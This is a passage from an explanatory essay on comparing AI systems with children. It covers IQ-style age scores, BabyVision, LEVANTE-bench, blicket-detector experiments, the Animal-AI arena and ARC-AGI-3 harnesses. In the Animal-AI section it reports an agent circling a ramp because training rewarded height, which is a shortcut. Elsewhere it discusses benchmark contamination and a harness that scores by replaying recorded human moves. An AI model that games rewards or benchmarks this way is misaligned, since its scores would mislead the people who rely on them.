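The company Opper then put the question to 53 models. On a single attempt, 11 said to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, and some gave both answers. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and only 71.5 percent chose driving. The question therefore exposed a common weakness in the models, but many people shared it, and a model's single reply did not reliably predict its next one.

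Screenshots are an even poorer guide, because people choose which ones to post. If a model gets the question right nine times in ten and 10,000 people try it, about 1,000 of them will see a mistake. Few of the other 9,000 will post a correct answer.

Developers may since have trained models on this question, as with Ullman's published stories, and a simple way to check for this is to change the errand. If the person only wants to buy a sponge at the car wash 50 metres away, they can walk, but a model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will still tell them to drive.

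## Test scores turned into ages: an IQ test, BabyVision and LEVANTE-bench

Humanity's First Exam and SimpleBench have no scores from children, but other researchers have used tests that children have taken. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave a preschool IQ test to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts, and its score was average for a four-year-old. The meaning of that score depends on how such tests turn answers into ages.

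### How a score becomes an age

Before selling a children's test, the publisher gives it to a large sample of children of every age it covers. The publisher turns their results into tables, called norms, which show how a later child's score compares with the sample. The test in this study, the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, covers ages four to seven, and the sample for its American edition reportedly included about 1,700 children.

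An IQ score compares a child with others of the same age. The average at each age is set at 100, and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. An age-equivalent score instead gives the age at which the average child gets the same number of points. A seven-year-old who gets as many points as the average five-year-old has an age-equivalent score of five and an IQ well below 100.

Age-equivalent scores can seem more exact than they are, because the scores of children of different ages overlap a great deal. Suppose four-year-olds average 16 points on a test and five-year-olds average 20, with a standard deviation of 5 points at each age. About one four-year-old in five will then score at least as high as the average five-year-old.

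Comparing two groups on one test also requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of getting each item right, whichever group they belong to. The intelligence-test item with the word "regatta" lacked it because equally able children did not all know the word. When a researcher gives a machine an age, the two groups are children and machines.

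If a single total is to describe both groups, the abilities behind it must also go together in the machine as they do in children. Here is an invented test with 20 questions about words and 20 about whether piles of blocks will fall:

| | Words | Blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average four-year-old | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Average five-year-old | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average six-year-old | 13 | 11 | 24 |
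| Average seven-year-old | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Program A | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Program B | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Both programs have an age-equivalent score of five, but A knows more words than the average seven-year-old and fails almost every question about blocks, while B does the opposite. The total is a reasonable summary for children, because a child who scores 20 points usually earns about half of them on each kind of question. Assuming the same split for Program A would give an error of nine points on each kind.

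The programs' ages also depend on how many questions of each kind the publisher included. If the test had 30 questions about words and 10 about blocks, and everyone were as accurate on each kind as before, the average five-year-old would still score 20. Program A would score 29, one point below the average seven-year-old's 30, and Program B would score 12, below the average four-year-old's 15.

A program Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s is an extreme case of an uneven profile. It solved picture analogies from an intelligence test, and its different versions scored from slightly below the typical ninth-grader to slightly above the typical twelfth-grader, who is in the last year of American high school. Its grade level didn't show how well it could do in any other school subject, because Evans had written it for those puzzles.

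### ConceptNet takes a preschool IQ test

ConceptNet stores statements, originally collected from volunteers on the web, as two concepts joined by one of about twenty relations. For example, it stores "a fawn is a deer" as "fawn", *IsA*, "deer". Ohlsson and colleagues used ConceptNet with AnalogySpace, a compressed version of it that groups concepts with similar properties and can suggest statements nobody entered.

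ConceptNet could not process the test's questions in plain English, so the team wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn them into queries. The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up all the examples here in the same style. Their code handled "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?" as follows.

1. It recognised a "why" question and removed the opening words.
2. ConceptNet's own language tools found four concepts in the rest: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer".
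3. The code dropped the single words that were already part of a longer concept, leaving "put sunscreen" and "summer".
4. AnalogySpace gave every possible answer a score for how strongly it was associated with those two concepts.
5. The code discarded answers whose relation did not suit a "why" question, keeping seven relations such as *Causes* and *UsedFor*, and returned the answer with the highest score.

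The result was "*UsedFor* box". None of these steps works out what sunscreen does to skin or why that matters more in summer.

For the real test, Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers using the publisher's guide. He then converted the points for each of the five parts into a scaled score, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 at every age.

| Part of the test | Question in the same style | Points | Scaled score for a four-year-old |
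|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 20 | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both …? | 24 | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 20 | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 3 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 2 | 7 |

About 84 percent of four-year-olds get a scaled score below 13, and about 16 percent get one below 7.

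A psychologist needs the test-taker's age to look up an IQ, and ConceptNet doesn't have an age in the relevant sense. The team therefore looked up its IQ as if it were four, five, six and seven. Its IQ was 100 at four, 88 at five and 72 at seven, so "four" is the age at which its result was average.

Even that age depended on which parts of the test were counted. The verbal IQ combines three of the five parts, and the examiner may choose them as long as at least two come from a core set. The standard choice put ConceptNet exactly in the middle of four-year-olds. ConceptNet's three best parts would have put it above 79 percent of them, and its three worst above 21 percent. All three choices follow the rules, much as the publisher of the invented test could have used either mixture of words and blocks.

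The "why" questions that make up most of the Comprehension part were among the hardest for ConceptNet. It did well when a stored fact answered the question. It returned "store food" when asked why we have refrigerators in our kitchens, and "become clean" when asked why we shower. But when asked why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, it returned "cut", which is relevant but doesn't connect the knife's sharpness to the danger to a mouth.

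The Word Reasoning part requires the test-taker to combine clues. In one item, the clues were that an animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best answers were "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". A child might guess "tiger", but is unlikely to say "farm" after hearing that the answer is a cat.

Some failures came from translating the questions into queries. The language tools treated "saw" as a form of "see", so a question about what a saw is used for got an answer about eyes. An earlier method treated "shake" and "hand" as separate concepts in "Why do people shake hands?", and its top answer was an epileptic fit. With "shake hand" as the only concept, the answers included thanking someone and meeting a friend. The score therefore measures both ConceptNet and the code around it, and better code might have raised the score.

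The system's score was also unstable in ways that a child's is not. When the team repeated the test on a new release of ConceptNet with about 5 percent more concepts, the scaled score for Similarities dropped from 19, the highest possible, to 13. The right answers were mostly still among the system's top five but no longer ranked first.

In 2013, the team presented preliminary results under the title "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". The 2015 paper still reports that score but denies that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, citing both the large differences between its scores on the parts of the test and ordinary common sense. The researchers therefore accept "a child's level" in its weakest sense, an equal score, and reject the stronger senses.

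### BabyVision and the three-year-olds

The *BabyVision* benchmark (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), with results from January 2026, tested the vision of models far more capable than ConceptNet. It has 388 questions about pictures, which need little language or general knowledge. The 22 types of question include finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and completing a pattern. About two-thirds of the questions require a written answer instead of a choice between options, which makes guessing less useful.

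Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 percent over three attempts. The table shows a few of the types.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
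| Find the Same | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Logic Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

The first two types both require following lines, yet Gemini did very well on one and badly on the other. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini on the first but higher on the second. Chen and colleagues put both types in the category "visual tracking", and a single score for that category would hide these differences.

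The comparison with children used only 20 of the benchmark's questions. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 had 45 minutes to answer them. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Each question was worth 5 points, so the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds was about four questions. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, its score on 20 questions will typically differ from 50 percent by about 11 points, so a different set of 20 might have widened or narrowed the gap considerably. The 20 questions also leave out at least two of the 22 types. The children all came from one school, and Chen and colleagues warn that results may differ in other populations.

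The comparison supports the claim that most models of that time were worse than six-year-olds at puzzles like these, but not the abstract's description of the puzzles as tasks that three-year-olds solve "effortlessly". The three-year-olds scored below Gemini, which was about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so they must have got at least a fifth of the questions wrong. They may have known less about taking tests or had trouble with the instructions, as well as being worse at the puzzles.

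The Decoder lowered the children's age further in its headline, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But the article compares the best model's 20.5 percent on counting blocks with a human score of 100 percent, which came from the sixteen adults.

### Answers in words, drawings and code

Chen and colleagues also blame the models' tendency to reason about pictures in words, which loses details such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this a "verbalization bottleneck". They noticed that people often solve such puzzles by drawing, such as by tracing the route through a maze or circling a difference.

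They therefore adapted 280 of the questions so that an image generator could answer by marking the picture. The best of three generators, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right, and none of them solved a maze. These results are no evidence that drawing is easier for models, but they don't refute the idea of a bottleneck either. A generator may fail because it cannot draw a line accurately, and a route through a maze counted as correct only if it matched the reference solution. The researchers did not give the drawing version to people, so they have not measured how much drawing helps people.

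Chen and colleagues trained a small open model on 1,400 puzzles similar to those in BabyVision, rewarding it for correct answers. Its overall BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent. They suggest that the training mainly improved reasoning in words, which helps little with following a line. A change of about one point is too small to establish this, although the lack of improvement fits their account.

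Six months later, the scores were much higher. Kimi (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's July announcement of its Kimi K3 model, lists BabyVision scores of 90.5 percent for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 percent for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2 percent, while its predecessor Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2 percent in January. Some Moonshot staff had helped create BabyVision.

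However, these models could write and run Python code, and the announcement gives no BabyVision scores without it. Code can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or search a maze for a way out. On ZeroBench, another visual test in the same table, code raised Kimi K3's score from 23 to 41 percent and Claude Fable 5's from 23 to 46 percent. So it is unclear how much of the improvement on BabyVision came from better perception and how much from using code. The questions have also been public since January, so the models may have trained on them, which could have raised their scores.

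The best AI systems no longer fail at BabyVision, at least when they can use code. It is harder to say whether they have overtaken the six-year-olds, because the July scores are for the full benchmark and the children answered only 20 questions. If a model solved a maze by running a search program, its score would match a child's without showing that it can follow a line by eye.

### LEVANTE-bench

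Tan and colleagues had far more data from children. LEVANTE-bench uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at schools in Colombia, 188 in a laboratory in Canada and 339 at home in Germany. The children did six kinds of task:

| Task | What the child has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to one of four pictures | 25% |
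| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Mathematics | Identify and compare numbers, do sums, work with fractions | 25% |
| Theory of mind | Answer questions about what people in a story believe or feel | 25–50% |
| Matrix reasoning | Choose the picture that completes a three-by-three pattern | 25% |
| Mental rotation | Choose which of two shapes is a rotated copy and not a mirror image | 50% |

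The software chose questions to suit each child's ability, to keep the tests from boring or frustrating the children. A seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old might both get 70 percent right, but on very different questions. The researchers therefore needed to estimate ability in a way that accounted for the difficulty of the questions.

They used the Rasch model, which gives each child *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ* on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

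P(right) = e^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*) / (1 + e^(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. For a child with an ability of 1.5 and a question with a difficulty of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the chance is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 percent. The team also allowed for guessing. With four options, a child who doesn't know the answer still has one chance in four of getting it right, which raises the chance to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80 percent. For mental rotation, they used a related model in which some questions distinguish between weaker and stronger children more sharply than others.

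By using a single number for ability, the formula assumes that a question with a lower difficulty is easier for everybody. Suppose counting some dots has a difficulty of −1 and adding two fractions has a difficulty of 2. A child with an ability of 0.5 who doesn't guess has an 82 percent chance of getting the first right and an 18 percent chance of getting the second right. A more able child does better on both, but no value of θ makes the fractions easier than the dots. A system that adds fractions correctly but miscounts dots doesn't fit anywhere on this scale, so the scale can't be used to give it an age.

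The models in LEVANTE-bench show some of this pattern. In mathematics, children did worst on multiplication and fractions, while the models on average did worst on counting objects in pictures. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes than with solid ones, and the models did the opposite. Tan and colleagues conclude that the questions may work differently for models and for children, a problem known as a lack of measurement invariance.

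The study tested open models of many sizes and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in different orders.

#### From perfect mathematics to guesswork

GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question right in the comparison of individual questions. Converted to an age, their mathematics score would be "at least 12", because the test has no harder questions. Yet on mental rotation, all the models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

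Badly worded instructions probably don't fully explain the failure on mental rotation. In preliminary trials with smaller models, no wording reliably raised the score above chance. Three models that developers had specially trained for spatial reasoning each scored 59 percent, but a model could get the same score by favouring the option in one position. Networks built for mental rotation can do it well, so the difficulty lies in how these general models handle pictures rather than in neural networks as such.

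For other tasks, the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In the trials, Qwen 0.8B, one of the smallest models, scored between 48 and 84 percent on vocabulary depending on the instructions. Converting those scores into ages would have given the same model several ages for the same words. For the main experiment, the team used one simple set of instructions that worked reasonably well for all the models.

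#### Three ways to compare models with children

Tan and colleagues did not calculate ages. They asked how closely the models resembled the children at three levels of detail.

The broadest comparison was of which tasks were hard for the models and for the children. The more accurate a model was, the more its pattern of difficulty tended to match the children's. But even the commercial models resembled the children less closely than one random half of the children resembled the other, mainly because the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation.

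Next they compared which questions within each task were hard for models and for children. The patterns were usually only weakly similar, though slightly more so for larger models. So even when the same tasks are hard for a model and a child, the reasons may differ. The perfect scores in mathematics could not be used in this comparison because they don't show which questions were harder for the model.

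The most detailed comparison concerned wrong answers. For each question, the researchers worked out how often children of similar ability chose each option and compared this with the model's choices. They measured the difference with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of choices match:

D = Σ *dₖ* ln(*dₖ* / *mₖ*)

Here *dₖ* is the share of children who chose option *k*, and *mₖ* is the share of the model's answers that were *k*. The researchers added a trillionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero. In this invented question, A is right and B is a tempting mistake.

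| | A | B | C | D | Divergence from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Model 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Random guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.4 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same accuracy as the children, but only Model 1 tends to make the same mistake they do. So the measure can detect a similarity that accuracy alone does not show.

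On theory of mind, the largest models matched abler children, and the smallest matched less able, often younger ones. The same pattern appeared in mathematics and sentence understanding. Of the findings in LEVANTE-bench, this comes closest to a claim that a model is at the level of a younger child, because it concerns errors as well as scores.

The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution, however. The random guesser has a low divergence from children who often choose wrongly, though it shares none of their misconceptions. Some of the smallest models scored close to chance. In the preliminary trials, Qwen 0.8B got 30 percent of the mathematics questions and 36 percent of the sentences right with the basic instructions. Young children and small models may therefore resemble each other partly because both guess when they don't know the answer.

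The high figure in the last row comes from the choices the model never made. If a model chooses an option 5 percent of the time, there is about a 60 percent chance that it won't choose it in ten attempts, and the formula then treats that choice as almost impossible. This makes consistent models look very different from children who are often wrong. Comparing only the wrong answers would help show whether small models and young children make the same mistakes.

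For vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the resemblance depended more on the particular model than on its size or the children's ability. On mental rotation, all the models looked much alike, and none did well enough to stand out. The rule that small models resemble young children therefore held for only half the tasks.

### The best case for using ages

No single age describes the systems in these studies. ConceptNet was above average for a four-year-old at defining words but well below average at explaining things. GPT 5.3 scored at the ceiling of a mathematics test for children up to 12, but barely above chance at recognising a rotated shape. The same unevenness appears in CogToM's reversed order of theory-of-mind tasks and in KiVA's picture analogies.

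But children have uneven profiles too, and psychologists still find norms useful. ConceptNet earned 20 points on both Vocabulary and Information, but the norms show that 20 is a high score for a four-year-old on Vocabulary and an average one on Information. By the same norms, its score of only 2 on Comprehension is about what a weaker four-year-old gets. Without scores from children, the researchers could not have told whether a low score reflected a hard part of the test or a weakness in ConceptNet.

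Norms also give researchers a fixed scale for comparing one system with the next. Ohlsson and colleagues recommend children's IQ tests for this purpose. The questions on these tests are kept secret, which has since become another advantage because they are less likely to appear in a model's training data. LEVANTE's questions, however, are available online.

An age is easiest to defend when it describes a single ability and the same kinds of question are hard for both the system and children. Sentence understanding came closest to this among the LEVANTE-bench tasks, because the kinds of sentence that were harder for children were mostly harder for the models too. Saying that a model understands sentences about as well as the average seven-year-old could therefore help people predict which sentences it will get wrong.

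The same statement about mathematics could mislead a teacher. A teacher who hears that a tutoring program does mathematics like a ten-year-old will expect it to count the apples in a picture, but the models had the most trouble with that kind of question.

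## Tasks learned by exploring: causal toys, virtual arenas and games without instructions

The questions in LEVANTE-bench, like the false-belief stories and the letter puzzles, give the test-taker all the information needed to answer. But a child with an unfamiliar toy has to find out how it works by pressing a button, seeing what it does and using the result to choose which button to press next.

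Remembered answers help less with a task like this. If an experimenter secretly picks which of three blocks will switch on a lamp, and picks again for every child, no website can contain the answer. A system could still use a remembered method, such as trying the blocks one at a time, but it would have to change its answer to fit what it finds, which it couldn't do with stored answers alone.

### A box that lights up

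The best-known toy of this kind is the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Psychologists call those objects "blickets", an invented word, so that children cannot rely on anything they have heard before. The box follows one of two rules. Either any one blicket sets it off, or it needs two at once. If A and B are blickets and C is not, the rules give these results:

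| Objects on the box | Any one blicket works | Two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lights up | Stays dark |
| B | Lights up | Stays dark |
| C | Stays dark | Stays dark |
| A and B | Lights up | Lights up |
| A and C | Lights up | Stays dark |
| B and C | Lights up | Stays dark |
| A, B and C | Lights up | Lights up |

A child doesn't know which objects are blickets, so she starts with eleven possible explanations. Seven belong to the one-blicket rule, because any one, any two or all three objects could be blickets. The other four belong to the two-blicket rule. Putting all three objects on the box lights it under all eleven, so the surest way to get the light teaches her nothing. These four trials would settle the matter:

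| Trial | Result | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stays dark | 7 |
| A and B | Lights up | 4 |
| B | Stays dark | 2 |
| A and C | Stays dark | 1 |

After the third trial, she can be sure that two blickets are needed, because A and B work together but neither works alone. The fourth trial shows that C is not a blicket, because a blicket would have worked with A.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave an on-screen version to 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. An overhypothesis is a general rule, such as "two are needed", that narrows down the possible explanations. Some children first watched a demonstration of two other boxes, one for each rule. The rest saw a demonstration that fitted many rules. Every child then played with a new box for as long as they liked.

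On average, the children lit the box within half a minute but experimented for about three minutes in total. Of those who had seen both rules, 71 percent tried enough combinations to establish which objects were blickets, compared with 32 percent of the others. When the experimenters asked about each object, the children picked out blickets better than chance but made mistakes. A program that used as few trials as possible needed about three and a half on average.

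About two-thirds of the children also put the same objects on the box in a different order, which the program never did. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children were considering possibilities the program's designers had excluded, such as that the order mattered or that the box worked only some of the time. Considering those possibilities is sensible with a real toy, though some of the reordering may just have been play.

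### The same box for machines

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave the box to reinforcement learning programs, which try actions and become more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The programs received a list of the objects instead of a picture. They could experiment first, then had to classify each object, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong one.

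Two widely used kinds of program practised for up to 120,000 rounds. They learned the arrangements they had practised, but did poorly on those the researchers had held back for the test. The researchers concluded that the programs had mainly memorised patterns, but acknowledged that such a small set of arrangements may provide too few examples to generalise from.

Another program learned from recordings of random play. It averaged 0.16 points out of 3, but 2.37 when the recordings included at least 15 steps of exploration before the quiz. The extra steps were also random, so at least part of the program's low first score came from having too little evidence.

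The comparison with children is uneven in both directions. The children needed only a few demonstrations, but they already had four years of practice with objects and switches, while the programs started with none.

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested language models on a different version of the task, describing children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA. For example, a model might be told that the blue and red objects together had lit the machine, and asked whether the red one was a blicket. The models did not infer the right rules.

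This tested how well the models could reason from somebody else's experiments, not whether they could design their own. The task may also have been harder than it sounds, because many of the children at the museum stopped before their records held enough evidence for anyone to be certain of the answer. Some models also drew on memory, citing the team's own published papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

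### A teapot instead of a compass

Yiu and colleagues also tested whether models could find new uses for familiar objects. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because it has a round base to trace. In a separate question, participants chose the object that goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler because people associate the two.

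The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Guessing would give 33 percent on either question.

| | Finds the usual companion | Finds the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

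Davinci-003 scored far below chance at finding the new tool, apparently because it followed the association and chose the ruler even when the task was to draw a circle. The same model produced the plans for moving gumballs that made no mechanical sense.

GPT-4's result is less clear, because it scored 9 points below the children and the reported margins of error are too wide to rule out chance. It scored 20 points below the adults, a gap much less likely to be due to chance. The table also doesn't show which age GPT-4 came closest to, because it combines three-year-olds with seven-year-olds. GPT-4o and o1 later beat people at choosing tools on CoreCognition, although those questions did not necessarily require using a tool in an unusual way.

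### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored all three papers. She uses these results to support her broader view that language models are a cultural technology, like writing, printing or libraries, which gives people access to what others have already found out.

Her argument starts from the fact that language models are trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Children copy other people too, sometimes including steps that have no effect, but they also form theories about how things work, test them by acting, and change them when the results don't fit. A model that learns only from text should therefore do well when people have already described the answer, and badly when the answer depends on a cause nobody has described.

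Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce something new. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They consider tracing a teapot different because the solver has to notice a property of the teapot unrelated to its usual purpose.

The position does not apply to all AI. Yiu and colleagues say that programs that learn by acting are closer in principle to children, even though the ones they tested did badly on the blicket task.

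### Children and agents in the same arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) is a larger comparison of children with programs of that kind. It compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents that developers had entered in a 2019 competition, using a virtual arena with walls, ramps, boxes and pieces of "fruit" that earn points. Most of the agents learned by reinforcement. The developers knew which objects the arena could contain but not the tasks, which came mostly from experiments on animals.

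Children and agents attempted the same 40 tasks, four at each of ten levels. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. This chance would be 50 percent if the two groups performed equally well.

| Level | Task | Agent beats child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach food in an open space | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better reward | 43% |
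| 3 | Get round or over obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Keep going when the view goes dark | 19% |
| 8 | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Compare numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Push objects to get at food | 25% |

Voudouris and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the children and the AI agents at the first two levels. The children did better on the other eight, most clearly with obstacles and hidden food. Both groups did badly at level 10, the closest to tool use, but at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

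Some of the failures suggest that the agents relied on shortcuts. They did much worse at simply reaching food when the walls and floor had unusual colours, which should make no difference. The two best agents drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. One of them, Trrrrr, had earned a reward in training for gaining height, and in one task it circled on a ramp instead of searching for food that had dropped out of sight.

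These results can't be used to match an agent to children of a particular age, because the older children did not do significantly better than the younger ones. Experience with video games seems to have mattered more than age. The children also played at home, where a parent might have helped, and had twice as long as the agents for each task.

The agents date from 2019, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. A follow-up, *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained new agents for the full set of tasks and compared them with an agent that moves at random and one that follows a fixed rule.

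### Games without instructions

By 2026, language models could explore for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each has several levels that combine what the player learned earlier.

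The ARC Prize Foundation scores players on its benchmark by how few moves they need, to penalise those who win by trying everything. If people typically finish a level in 10 moves and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent. At 100 moves, it would score 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

This penalty is meant to discourage programs from solving games by searching through moves. In a trial contest in 2025, the winning program learned which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels across three hidden games, largely through this informed search. But the score counts only moves, so a model can still do any amount of calculation before making one.

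The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily score 100 percent. The benchmark has no scores from children.

The foundation reported later scores in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). All the scores below come from games it does not publish.

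| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 3 September, provider's harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6's March average of 0.5 percent means that it finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their value. The foundation stopped each attempt at a level after five times the usual human number of moves, so any level a model finished earned at least 4 percent.

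A score of 62.7 percent is harder to interpret. A model could get it by finishing every level with about a quarter more moves than people need, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest, which would suggest a different weakness.

Telling a model how a game works can help explain its failures, because the model then only has to apply the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) runs its own discovery games with and without giving the model the rules. It also recreates five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to test how much of their difficulty is visual. The match is only approximate, since some of the original puzzles are spatial.

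### What a harness contributes

To play a game, a language model needs a program around it, called a harness, that supplies the current picture, carries out the chosen move and controls how much of the history to include next time. The harness may also provide tools, such as a way to run code.

In these games, the record of past moves can quickly outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so 200 moves produce more than 800,000 cells. If the harness drops the early moves, the model may lose the evidence for a rule it worked out from them.

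In March, the foundation gave every model the same brief prompt and no tools, and carried each reply forward to the next turn. It called this using no harness, because nothing in the set-up was specific to the games. In September, it used the same standard harness for every company's models. It treats the resulting score of 62.7 percent as the one to use when comparing models. The score of 99.9 percent came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the history.

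Suppose two children each play one of these games with a helper. One helper writes down every move and what happened. The other writes "match the shape in the corner". If the first child wins, she has worked out the rule herself, using the notes as a memory aid, whereas the second child was given part of the solution.

A harness can do either job, so it matters what the harness supplies. The foundation worries about the second kind, with which a score partly measures the designers' intelligence. The most extreme example is a harness the foundation released itself, which scores 100 percent on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. Like Block's lookup table, it needs no reasoning while it plays.

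For this reason, the foundation does not count scores on the public games as progress. Academic teams mostly have to use these games anyway, because the private games are not available for general research. *Schema* (2026), whose agent builds programs to represent a game's rules, and *VISTA* (2026), a harness for visual reasoning, both use the 25 public games.

The March paper also reports an experiment with a harness from Duke University that let a model write code to search its past moves. In a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. In another, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the pictures and give moves in the right format, so its failure without the harness had some other cause.

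The foundation concludes that success with an engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Neither game is among the three the paper lists as the harness's targets, so the harness apparently helped with one unfamiliar game but not with another.

The Next Web's headline in September was *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the ability to learn whatever a person can. The 99.9 percent score does belong to the combination of model and harness, but the headline understates the model's contribution. Without OpenAI's features, Astra still scored 62.7 percent on games it had not seen. If the features only preserve the history, the model still has to interpret it.

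The 37-point difference between the scores also doesn't measure the harness's contribution alone. A complete record helps only a player who can infer a rule from it, and even that player may fail once the record is lost. Testing the same features on very different long tasks would help show whether they are a general memory aid or particularly suit these games.

### Discovery by language models

Astra's results are the best evidence against Gopnik's position as it applies to current models. No text describes the rules of the private games, so a system that could only pass on what people had written should have done about as badly as the March models.

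Memory of similar games might still explain part of the success. The foundation believes memory helped models with its earlier grid puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. A developer could also generate huge numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this approach harder but not impossible.

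A better answer for Gopnik's supporters is that training has changed since Yiu and colleagues claimed that machines may need more than text and images to innovate as a small child does. Developers now also reward models for reaching answers that a program can check, which is closer to learning from the consequences of one's actions. According to the March paper, models not trained to reason in this way still did poorly even on the first ARC puzzles, from 2019. This supports the narrower claim about learning from text alone, but Astra's scores are evidence against any claim that language models in general cannot discover new rules.

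In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) was still defending a difference between children and AI in July, nine days before the score of 30 percent. These games do not test one such difference, curiosity. The prompt in March told each model that its goal was to win, whereas the children at the museum kept trying new combinations for minutes after they had made the box light up.

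## How to test a claim that a system reasons

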